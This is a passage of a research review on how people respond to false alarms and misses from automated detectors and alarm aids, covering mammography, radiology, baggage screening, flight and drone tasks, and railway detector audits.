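If marks draw readers away from the rest of the image, one remedy is to hide them until the reader has finished searching. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 20 students each. "Computer-aided detection" is the usual name for an older generation of software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists.

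The students had no medical training, but Kunar taught them what the masses looked like. In each condition they judged 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a mass. A red box surrounded the mass in 60 of these and marked the wrong place in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on mammograms without a mass, so 60 of the 305 boxes, about 20%, were correct.

In both experiments, one condition showed students the boxes immediately. In the other condition, students answered first. They could then ask to see the boxes in Experiment 1, while in Experiment 2 they always saw the boxes and then answered again.

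| When students saw the boxes | Masses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** at once | 26% | 30% |
| On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| **Experiment 2:** at once | 29% | No significant difference |
| Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Letting students choose whether to see the boxes worked badly for finding masses, mainly because they asked for them on only 34% of the images. Always showing the boxes after students had first looked at the image without them gave the best results. The improvement came from images with a misplaced box, where students missed far fewer masses than when they saw the box at once. For masses with no box, the order made no significant difference.

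But when the box was correct, students missed more masses if they saw it afterwards (11%) than if they saw it at once (6%). Kunar suggests that people who have already answered "no" may stick to that answer and dismiss a box that contradicts it.

Whether it is better to show the boxes afterwards should therefore depend on how often they are right. In Kunar's averages, doing so reduced misses by roughly 15 to 28 percentage points on masses without a correct box, depending on the weight given to each type of image, but increased them by 5 points on correctly boxed masses. These effects would cancel out if the detector correctly marked about 75% to 85% of masses. Above that, showing the boxes at once would lead to fewer misses. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a better detector.

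The benefit of showing boxes later may also have been inflated, because students only had to answer whether a mass was present, without pointing to it. If the box surrounded healthy tissue and a student mistook that tissue for a mass, the answer "present" still counted as correct. This may also explain why students missed fewer masses with a misplaced box than with no box, which is surprising if misplaced boxes are so distracting. Students took only about half a second to give their second answer, so they were not searching again. Kunar thinks they probably assumed that the software had noticed something they had overlooked.

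Their first answers took only 1.25 seconds on average, against 25 seconds or more for the British readers. This makes it risky to apply the result to hospitals, although American regulators already require readers to view the images without marks before they turn on computer-aided detection. Kunar notes that this rule may have a drawback, because in earlier work by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search.

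Huegli and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kunar and colleagues as evidence that miscues harm radiologists even more than screeners, but the participants in that experiment were also untrained readers. There is therefore less direct evidence of how misplaced marks affect professionals than there appears to be.

### What radiologists think of false alarms

Radiologists who use a detector every day complain more about its false alarms than about its misses. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists at an American practice that reads scans remotely and uses software to mark possible bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The researchers did not check the radiologists' opinions against their performance or the software's real error rates.

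| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI rarely misses clinically important bleeding | 43.1% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
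| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |

Besides the 18.5%, some radiologists chose "neutral", so fewer than 81.5% found the false alarms unacceptable. Still, the written comments leave little doubt that many were annoyed. About a third of the radiologists mentioned false alarms, often caused by harmless calcium deposits or streaks in the image. Some also complained that the result arrived after they had finished with the scan, when it could only create extra work or legal worries.

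These opinions are consistent with the mammography results, in which false marks took up readers' time but did not lead them to call back more healthy women. Radiologists also see every false alarm but notice a miss only if they find the bleeding themselves, so complaints are a poor measure of which error does more harm.

Only four of the 65 admitted to looking less thoroughly when the AI found nothing. The British readers' results suggest that the true number may be higher, although they were different people using a different tool. Radiologists have professional reasons not to admit to looking less thoroughly, and they may not know they do it. Almost nobody reported trusting the AI over their own first impression, but a reader who sees the AI's output together with the image may never form an independent impression, and so would not notice a conflict. Pesapane advises residents to finish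 their own reading before opening the AI output, and to record each disagreement.

### What expertise protects against

Expertise mainly helps people reject wrong marks, but it also helps them find unmarked targets that look distinctive to a trained eye. The airport screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the detector framed only 75%, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. Bombs have several recognisable parts that screeners train to spot, such as a power source, a detonator and wires. The number of false frames in harmless bags also made no significant difference to how often screeners wrongly reported a threat.

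The British readers found only 39% of the unmarked cancers. The targets may explain part of the difference. X-ray experts had set the simulated detector's alarms by hand, whereas the mammography cases included those where a real AI system had failed, which may be harder for people too. But the readers had found 71% of the same cancers without AI, so they were capable of finding many of the cancers they later missed.

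Chavaillaz and colleagues compared professional screeners with students who were beginners, with 15 people in each of four groups. Participants searched greyscale images for guns and knives, either alone or with an aid that made false alarms and miscues but no misses. Those with the aid could turn its marks off.

| Measure | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
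|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Targets correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Reported a target when the aid did | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reported no target when the aid did not | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | – | 4.27 | – | 3.95 |

The aid helped the students but hardly helped the screeners, probably because the screeners could already find most of the targets. The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, and Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging how reliable it was. But the screeners would have agreed with it more often even if they had ignored it. If the aid's errors were evenly divided between false alarms and miscues, 80% of the marked images contained a target, and none of the unmarked ones did. Someone who judged every image correctly without looking at the marks would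 then have agreed with the aid on 80% of the marked images and 100% of the unmarked ones. The screeners' rates of 76% and 96% may reflect only good eyesight and training.

Students who reported more trust in the aid also agreed with its marks more often (correlation 0.56), but the screeners showed no such link (−0.06). Confident professionals may judge the image for themselves, regardless of how much they trust the aid. But with only 15 students and 12 screeners, the correlations are too uncertain to show that the groups really differed.

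Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists judged 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings of suspicion by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases overall. The least experienced followed it in 41.7% and the most experienced in 30.0%. There were only two radiologists at each level, and the errors were in ratings rather than marks. Still, the pattern agrees with an earlier study, reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), in which wrong AI suggestions impaired mammogram readers at every level of expertise.

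Because training doesn't reliably prevent the harm from miscues, Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every framed bag for a further check, whatever they think of the frame, while still searching all the images themselves. The check would be a hand search or an explosives trace test. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, about one harmless bag in 14 would be checked, and newer scanners with a rate of 5% would reduce this to one in 20. A hand search can find the knife wherever the frame was, but an explosives test alone would not. Breast screening programmes could not easily adopt the same rule, because calling back every woman with a marked mammogram would put many healthy women through further tests and worry.

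## How do misses and false alarms change what people do with a detector?

Most experiments find that false alarms make people slower or less willing to act when a detector marks something, and that misses make them keep searching when it marks nothing. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also make people stop relying on the detector when it marks nothing, even if it never misses. Much of the evidence comes from research on alarms, in which people typically deal with one alarm at a time, often while doing another task.

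### When an alarm deserves a response

Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that compliance and reliance should depend on different probabilities. According to a restatement by Wiczorek and colleagues, including Meyer, compliance should depend on the chance that an alarm is right (the positive predictive value), and reliance on the chance that silence is right (the negative predictive value).

Suppose a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate examines 1,000 images, of which 50 contain a target. It marks 45 of those 50 and raises 95 false alarms on the other 950:

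chance that an alarm is right = 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

chance that silence is right = 855 / (855 + 5) = 99.4%

The detector classifies 90% of the images correctly, but 68% of its alarms are false. Someone who checked every alarm and never made a mistake would reject that 68%, so a user who ignores many alarms may be well calibrated.

If the person can't check, the best response depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a target is present, m the cost of ignoring a target and k the cost of responding to nothing. Responding is worthwhile when:

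p > k / (k + m)

Responding to an alarm is justified only if ignoring a target is at least 2.1 times as bad as responding when there is no target (95/45). Responding without an alarm is justified only if ignoring a target is at least 171 times as bad (855/5). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a user with no other information should ignore every alarm. Someone looking for bombs should act on every alarm and may have reason to search the unmarked images too.

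The two probabilities don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of error, because each depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Detector (5% of images contain a target) | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 32.1% | 99.4% |
| 90% hits, 20% false alarms | 19.1% | 99.3% |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 29.6% | 98.8% |

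More misses therefore give a sensible user a reason to rely less and also a small reason to comply less. Many experimenters have avoided this complication by using aids that make only one kind of error.

### False alarms that seemed to damage both behaviours

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) is the best-known test of whether the two behaviours are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge to work out whether its value had left a safe range. In three of the four groups, a synthesised voice warned them when an automated aid judged that the value had left that range.

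Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and in half of them the gauge left its range, which counted as a failure. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a third gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty aids were right on 60% of the trials. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and a coloured flash after each trial showed whether their answer was right.

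In the table, tracking error covers only the seconds before any failure or alarm. A higher value means the student did worse on the joystick task, presumably because they were watching the gauge. The response times are for failures that the aid announced, or comparable failures in the group without an aid.

| Group | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Tracking error | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Response time (seconds) |
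|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 131 | 3.03 | 0.91 |
| Perfect aid | 100% | 100% | 98 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Aid with false alarms | 56% | 100% | 243 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Aid with misses | 100% | 56% | 182 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

(Dixon and colleagues' text gives the tracking errors of the first two groups the other way round. This looks like a slip, because they conclude that the perfect aid may have helped.)

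As Meyer's argument predicts, students whose aid missed failures tracked less well than those with the perfect aid, but responded just as fast when an alarm sounded. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms. This is a mild form of the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. These students rarely ignored true alarms, and reported 93% of the failures the aid announced. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge before responding.

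The false-alarm group also tracked less well before any alarm had sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

The students with the false-alarm aid may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm. The aid gave one in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student could be fairly sure that an alarm was coming. Preparing this way would have been reasonable even for someone who fully trusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but note that these students were slower to decide, which would be odd if their preparation had worked. They could still have been preparing, since a hard-to-read gauge and an unreliable alarm would slow the decision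 anyway. The experiment is also small, with only eight students per group and one excluded from the miss group.

The students caught the aid's misses far more often than people did in the letter-search experiments. They went along with the aid on only 5% of the failures it missed, but on 35% of its false alarms. They knew their aid missed most failures, and each failure stayed on the gauge until they reported it or the trial ended. People can evidently catch misses when they expect them and have time to look.

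### What happened in later experiments

Few aids make only one kind of error, and people may treat an aid whose alarms or silences are always correct as a special case. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore gave the 60 students in their digit search task aids that made both misses and false alarms, with red "threat" cues and green "no threat" cues. The students received feedback after every answer.

For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, while green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Both groups complied with the red cues about equally. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, while red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The group with the more reliable red cues relied on the green cues, but the group with the less reliable red cues showed no reliance on them. This is better evidence of a spillover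 from false alarms than the tracking result, because a cue appeared before every aided image and there was no second task to disrupt. But with about 15 students per group, an effect of misses on compliance could have gone unnoticed.

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, studied an automated aid in a target-detection task. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, the study found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues: false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Here too, each aid either never gave a false alarm or never missed a target. A later baggage-screening experiment, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that false alarms cause more disuse than misses even when the two errors look alike. People reported targets faster with an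 aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but neither speed nor accuracy showed a general asymmetry.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) found that false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses did the reverse, as Meyer's argument implies. The 88 participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a warning system that was prone to false alarms for some people and to misses for others. The system was 90% reliable in one part of the experiment and 60% reliable in another.

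In Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, 68 people monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani, in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, lists the four versions of the aid: one was perfect, and three were 70% reliable, prone to false alarms, to misses or to neither. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. The results were:

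- Trust was lower with all three faulty aids than with the perfect one, by similar amounts. It grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid.
- Compliance was lower with the aid prone to false alarms than with the one prone to misses.
- Reliance was lower with the aid prone to misses than with the one prone to false alarms.

The comparison between the two biased aids supports the direct effects but can't rule out a spillover, because false alarms could also have reduced reliance somewhat, though less than misses did.

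Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a benefit from extra false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of aircraft on a conflicting course. In one experiment the alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in the next it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but their tracking improved.

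The error counts for the simple on-off version of the alert help explain this. With the second alert, the chance that an alarm was right fell from 78% to 72%, but the chance that silence was right rose from 71% to 82%. By Meyer's reasoning, the pilots should have complied with alarms a little less and relied on silence more, which fits what happened. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm aid's silence was no more reliable than the perfect aid's, so no such gain offset the harm from the false alarms.

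### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

One explanation for the spillover is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, as they did in the letter-search experiments. Müller notes that an earlier study by Madhavan and colleagues found that easily noticed misses and easily noticed false alarms had similar effects on trust. The equal fall in trust in the drone experiment also fits this explanation. But in the digit search, feedback showed people both kinds of error and the spillover still occurred. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to alarms even when the display gives both cues equal prominence, which would be hard to rule out.

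False alarms also interrupt other work, which is a serious problem for the tracking experiment because the false-alarm aid gave spoken alerts in 72 trials, the perfect aid in 40 and the miss-prone aid in eight. Interruptions can't explain the digit search results, because the students had nothing else to do. They also don't fit easily with the results of Wickens and Colcombe, whose pilots tracked better with the alert that sounded more often.

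Perhaps false alarms lower trust in the whole system, so that people doubt it when it is silent as well as when it raises an alarm. If so, it is puzzling that misses don't reduce compliance in the same way. Chancey and colleagues found that trust helped to explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but their analysis favoured the view that it did not explain why misses reduced reliance. Yamani reports the same pattern for the drone experiment. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a study of 44 people, trust partly explained why participants agreed more often with a more reliable system, but did not explain the effects of error type.

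General distrust may still matter when the stakes are high. Chancey and colleagues found that false alarms were linked to reliance through trust, but only in the high-risk group. This trust concerned how the system worked rather than what it was for.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, investigated a different possible cause, that people may be especially afraid of missing something. They had 72 students do the digit search again, but let them give up two points to see the image for another three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue.

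When the aid was prone to false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer often rechecked both "target" and "no target" cues, while those who thought they were sorting tissue rechecked much less. When the aid was prone to misses, students mainly rechecked "no target" cues, whichever task they thought they were doing. They rechecked "no target" cues more often even when both kinds of cue were 80% reliable.

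This last result suggests that reliance is fragile because people are reluctant to overlook a target, whatever kind of error made them doubt the aid. This explanation fits the experiments better than noticeability or interruption alone. But the description of the task made no clear difference to how often students rechecked with the other two aids, which is odd if fear of a miss drives rechecking. Each combination of aid and description also had only 12 students. The direct effects of each kind of error are well supported, while the spillover probably depends on the stakes and on how the aid presents its cues.

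### Why trust ratings may not change

If two detectors make the same total number of errors, people may trust them equally even when the kinds of error differ. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with a task close to ordinary object detection. Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, and in some parts of the experiment a rectangle marked where a simulated detector had reported one. The detector had two settings, both correct on 83% of the images. One setting raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the other raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

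Trust did not differ between the settings. But when the researchers did not disclose the false-alarm rate, people were more ready to report a mine with the setting that raised more false alarms. They seem to have followed the detector's tendency to mark things, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The settings differed only modestly, though. Alarms were right 79% of the time with the setting that raised more false alarms and 87% with the other, so even the less reliable alarms were usually worth following.

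A 2023 mine-detection experiment used a larger difference between the two error rates. Fifty people made a first judgement of each sonar image, then saw advice from an automated system and from a supposed human teammate, whose answers also came from the program. Either adviser could draw a box around a suspected mine. For one group, the automated system made false alarms on 25% of the images and misses on 5.6%. For the other group, the researchers reversed these rates. The supposed teammate was slightly more reliable and made equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

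Trust in the automation fell over the session in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But people whose automated system made few false alarms trusted their human teammate more, and only they became more confident in their own ability, possibly because the participant or the teammate could mark mines the automation missed and seem more capable by comparison.

Neither mine-detection experiment gave people feedback while they were using the detector. The participants were also novices. Knocton and colleagues point out that novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a correct mark, and a false alarm that people don't recognise can't do much damage to their trust. With about 25 people per group, the 2023 experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. These results don't show that experienced users would trust a detector equally whatever errors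 it made.

### How strongly people respond to reliability

In a University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined results from 22 publications to estimate how much people's behaviour changes with the reliability of an automated aid. In every study, people did a second task alongside the one with the aid. Schuler distinguished between following the aid "blindly" and checking its advice against other information. The table shows the average change for each 10-point rise in the chance that the aid's alarm or silence was right.

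| Response | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid without checking | +7.4 points | +8.9 points |
| Checked first | −5.2 points | −9.0 points |

These effects are substantial, but the difference between +7.4 and +8.9 was not significant, so there is no good evidence that people respond more strongly to the reliability of silence than to that of alarms. Checking appeared more sensitive to reliability after silence than after alarms, but that difference was also not significant (p = 0.08) and rests on three publications for alarms and two for silence.

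Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which blind compliance dropped by about 25% when the chance that an alarm was right fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance dropped by as much when the chance that silence was right fell only from 98% to 93%. Compared in percentage points, these results seem to show that people are far more sensitive to misses. But the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, while the share of wrong silences rose 3.5 times, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to how often they meet an error compared with what they are used to, the two reactions were about equally strong.

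The average slopes can also hide quite different strategies. Some people match their behaviour to the probabilities, following about 70% of alarms if 70% are right. Without any other information, this makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas following every alarm would make them right 70% of the time. Others follow nearly all alarms or ignore nearly all of them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler also summarises, most people did one or the other when they couldn't check the alarms. They ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were right, which is sensible if following a false alarm is about as bad as ignoring a true one.

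When Manzey and colleagues let people check whether alarms were true, the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones, shrank dramatically. It stayed small even when checking took more effort, but people began ignoring alarms again when their other task became harder. Someone using an object detector can usually check a box by looking at the image, so false boxes may slow users down more often than they make them ignore true ones. A hurried user might still ignore true boxes.

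People can adjust to an aid's reliability and still use it poorly. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies, people use alarm systems less than they should. In the digit search by Wiczorek and colleagues, students in the two groups with the better aids reached a sensitivity (d′) of only 2.39 in their last block, when following every cue would have given 3.03. They would have done better by ignoring fewer cues, although ignoring alarms can be an appropriate response to an aid's reliability.

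The evidence is less clear on which error does more harm to the final result. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, analysed 12 studies for the US aviation regulator and estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right more than 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). They found no reliable relationship between the aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the chance that an alarm was right, but the studies varied too much to rule out an effect.

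### From one alarm to many boxes

In most of these experiments, an alarm or its absence applied to the whole trial. In an image with ten boxes, each box marks something as a target, and the absence of boxes elsewhere implies that the rest can be ignored. A user can accept some boxes, reject others and still search the unmarked areas. Compliance can therefore be measured fairly naturally as the share of boxes a person accepts, but reliance has no similarly natural measure.

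The number of objects changes how much reliance is sensible. If a detector finds each object with probability r, and its misses are independent of one another, then for an image with N objects:

chance that nothing is missing = r^N

If a detector has a recall of 0.9 and its misses are independent, it has a 90% chance of finding every object in an image with one object, but only a 35% chance in an image with ten. Someone using it on the ten-object image should usually keep searching, even though the detector's recall is the same. In real images, misses probably cluster where objects are small or hidden, so the detector would find every object in more images than this calculation suggests, but would miss more objects in each of the others on average.

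Interruptions should matter less, because the boxes usually appear together and the user is already looking at the image. How easily people notice errors may also differ, since an unmarked fish stands out among marked ones, while people may be more likely to believe a false box when it appears with nine correct ones. None of the alarm experiments tested whether one bad box makes people doubt the others in the same picture.

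The aquarium experiment is the closest parallel, but its results can't separate compliance from reliance. When de Witte and colleagues doubled the number of boxes, the detector, like the false-alarm aid in the tracking experiment, missed nothing, and people took almost five seconds longer per picture. They may have spent that time checking the extra boxes, which would be reduced compliance, or searching for creatures the detector might have missed, which would be reduced reliance. Eye tracking could distinguish the two, as could asking people to accept or reject each box and then add any that were missing.

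## Which errors do people judge most harshly?

People judge an error most harshly when it looks dangerous or easy to avoid. In experiments with railway images, participants rated misses lower than false alarms, mostly because some of the missed people were close to the train. In the alarm experiments, false alarms often did more damage than misses, but the tasks were different. The railway participants only judged the detector's output, with plenty of time to spot its errors, and did not have to work with the detector.

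### Ratings of a railway detector

Müller studied what influences people who audit detectors for driverless trains. In each of three experiments, 33 volunteers with no special expertise looked at 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks. Red ellipses covered the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had chosen what to mark. Participants saw the original image beside the marked one and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done, first for each image and then for the whole sequence. They also explained their ratings in writing.

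In a third of the sequences, the detector's marks were perfect. In another third, it missed people who were relatively hard to see because they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The last third differed between experiments. The table gives the mean ratings for whole sequences.

| Experiment | Perfect output | Misses of hard-to-see people | Remaining third |
|---|---|---|---|
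| 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (obvious misses) |
| 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarms) |
| 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (misses with false alarms) |

Participants in Experiment 1 rated the detector almost 29 points lower when it missed a hard-to-see person, and only another 12 points lower when it missed an obvious one. The large first drop isn't explained by some of the "hard-to-see" people being fairly easy to spot, because ratings were only about 70 even when the missed people were barely visible.

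People seem to have started near the top of the scale and deducted points for faults. They gave no extra credit for difficult work, so a detector that found everyone in a crowd scored no higher than one that found a single person.

Two errors together cost less than the sum of their separate costs:

- False alarm alone (Experiment 2): 95.1 − 78.8 = 16.3
- Miss alone (Experiment 3): 95.8 − 71.5 = 24.3
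- Both together (Experiment 3): 95.8 − 65.1 = 30.7

The separate costs add up to 40.6, about ten points more than the combination cost. Once participants had marked a sequence down for a miss, a false alarm took off only another 6.4 points. (Müller puts the cost of a false alarm alone at 21.2, but that is its distance from 100, not from the rating for perfect output.)

This comparison mixes two groups of people, and the group in Experiment 3 was more lenient, deducting about a fifth less for the same misses. If that group had been equally lenient about false alarms, the separate deductions would still add up to 37.6, so the result looks sound. Performance showed the opposite pattern in the chocolate-bar experiments, where the combined error did more harm than the two separate errors added together.

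Ratings also changed unevenly with the number of affected images. Averaged over both kinds of miss in Experiment 1, they were 68.9 when the detector missed someone in two of the ten images, 55.5 for three images and 57.8 for all ten. People rated a detector that missed someone in three images no higher than one that never found them, though the first is surely better.

### Danger mattered more than the kind of error

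Participants took danger into account even though an instruction video had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. The next table shows how ratings changed with the position of the missed person or the object mistaken for a person. All the missed people in the table were hard to see. "In the train's path" means that a passing train would hit the person or object.

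| Position | Misses, Experiment 1 | Misses, Experiment 2 | False alarms, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | – |
| In the path, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | – |
| In the path, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | – |
| Outside the path, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 81.8 |

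The 45.6-point gap between the top and bottom rows of Experiment 1 was that experiment's largest effect, nearly four times the difference between hard-to-see and obvious misses. Each participant saw only 16 sequences of each kind, an average of two or three per position, but the overall trend is convincing because the same pattern appeared in the other two experiments.

Danger also explains much of the difference between misses and false alarms. Only two sequences had a false alarm in the train's path, so Müller compared the two errors outside the path. There, participants rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only when the person or object was less than 40 metres away. At greater distances, the ratings were nearly the same. These experiments don't establish how people would rate a false alarm right in front of the train, which could cause an emergency stop.

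Danger may explain some of the difference between obvious and hard-to-see misses. People who look tiny are usually far away, so the train may still have time to brake. Müller also notes that hard-to-see people often appeared early in a sequence and became clearer later, so the detector was only slow to find them, whereas in an obvious miss it often lost someone it had already found. In the most dangerous position, participants judged misses of hard-to-see people more harshly than obvious misses, with mean ratings of 36.3 and 44.9. Müller did not test this difference, and the hard-to-see group included people lying on the tracks, which may have alarmed participants more.

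Participants' written explanations also suggest that position matters. In Experiment 1, about 14% of the explanations mentioned whether someone was on the tracks and about 15% mentioned the distance to the train. No other feature of the scene came up as often. A few participants lowered their rating because the detector had marked people who were obviously safe, even though it was supposed to mark them. Several lowered it because the detector had not marked a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks, although the instructions said it should mark only people.

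Müller concludes that people can't easily judge detection separately from danger. This is a problem for an audit meant to measure detection alone, since a detector could get a worse rating just because the test images show more people on the tracks. But if the audit is meant to predict harm, it makes sense to consider danger, and recall is the cruder measure because it counts every missed person equally.

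Professionals might judge danger differently. In *Beyond object identification* (2025), train drivers assessing collision risk considered the context and people's actions and mental states, while the volunteers mostly looked at where people were. Müller thinks railway experts might give danger even more weight, and AI experts might pay closer attention to what the system can do.

### One person or many, one image or ten

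The number of people in the scene affected ratings of misses but not of false alarms. The table below gives precision for an image in which the detector marks everyone correctly and also marks one object as a person.

| People in the sequence | Rating of misses | Rating of false alarms | Precision with one false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 78.6 | 50% |
| 2–4 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 67–80% |
| 5–7 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 83–88% |
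| 8 or more | 57.8 | 78.4 | 89% or more |

These ratings are from Experiment 2, and misses followed the same pattern in the other two experiments. Participants rated missing the only person present as much worse than missing someone in a small group. This roughly matches recall, which falls more from a single miss when fewer people are present. The drop in ratings for large groups doesn't match recall, but Müller notes that those sequences often showed people in danger, such as when crossing the tracks.

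Participants judged a false mark about equally harshly whether it was one of two marks or one of nine. They may have counted it as one mistake, whereas precision depends on the share of marks that are correct. If this holds elsewhere, precision will overstate how bad a false mark seems in a picture with few marks compared with one with many.

Participants also rated sequences containing errors lower than they rated the individual images on average. In Experiment 1, the rating for a whole sequence was 8.3 points below the average for its ten images when the misses were hard to see, and 15.1 points below when they were obvious. In Experiment 2, the gap was 10.8 points for misses and about half that for false alarms. There was no such gap when the marks were perfect, so a few bad images seem to have affected the sequence rating more than the good ones did.

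Participants always rated the images before the sequence. By the time they rated the sequence, they knew every fault and had just watched the sequence again, which could have made them stricter. An auditor who rated only whole sequences might be more lenient.

### Errors that look easy to avoid

An obvious error can make people doubt a system even on tasks where it deserves their trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), whose study Müller draws on, tested this in two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, and it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

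People whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid made errors only on difficult trials, and they disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

These people seem to have assumed that an aid that fails at something easy would be even worse at something hard. That is usually true of a colleague, but a detector can fail on an image that anyone would get right and still find faint targets better than people do. *Learning From the Slips of Others* offers a simpler explanation, that errors stand out more when people can easily do the task themselves. On a difficult trial, the user may not realise that the aid was wrong. Both explanations may be true.

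Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, found a related preference for errors that make sense to a human. They interviewed ten machine learning students and five engineers who had used three image classifiers, which name what an image shows but don't locate it. The classifiers chose among ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and airplane, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. Each participant saw ten predictions for every combination of classifier and display, and labelled the images themselves.

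Several participants said they minded a wrong answer less if it was plausible. Mistaking a cat for a dog, for example, was better than mistaking it for an airplane. From interview comments alone, Heuer and Breiter could not measure how much each kind of error reduced trust. All the participants also knew something about machine learning. Still, the railway ratings are consistent with these comments, since obvious misses scored lower than hard-to-see ones.

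Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could design a classifier's errors to show users how accurate it is. Plausible errors would increase trust, and implausible ones would serve as a warning. Such warnings could be useful, but plausible errors are also harder to catch. If developers only made errors look more plausible, people could trust the detector more while correcting fewer of its mistakes.

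### How much one false positive costs

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the seriousness and timing of an error affect users' trust. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each person reviewed 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then saw the right answer.

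The system made either no errors or one false positive, which came first, last or at a random point. The researchers found mild and severe errors by first asking 117 other people to judge candidate images. At the end, participants rated their trust by answering the same 12 questions as in the aquarium experiment. The table gives the average answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

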